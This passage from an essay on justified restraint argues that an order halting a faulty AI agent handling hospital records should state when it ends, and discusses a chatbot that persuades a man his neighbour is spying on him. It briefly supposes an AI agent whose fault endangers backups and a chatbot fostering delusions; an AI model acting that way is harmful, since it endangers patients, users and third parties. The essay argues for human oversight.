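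The third lesson, that force used to inform somebody should end once he is informed, does not apply to AI. Even if the company with the hospital records understands the fault perfectly, that alone makes the patients no safer. But the more general rule behind the lesson, that a restriction should last only as long as the reason for it, does apply. An order to halt the agent should include the condition for ending it, for instance fifty trials in which the backups survive. Otherwise a company could repair the fault and still be unable to restart the agent, and a temporary order would become a ban that nobody had openly defended.

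Sometimes both kinds of reason apply to the same person. Five of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* described harm to others. Suppose a chatbot has persuaded a man that his neighbour is spying on him. While he is too ill to reflect, others may restrain him for his own sake, but that reason ends when he recovers his judgement. If he is then calm but still means to attack the neighbour, they may keep restraining him to protect the neighbour.
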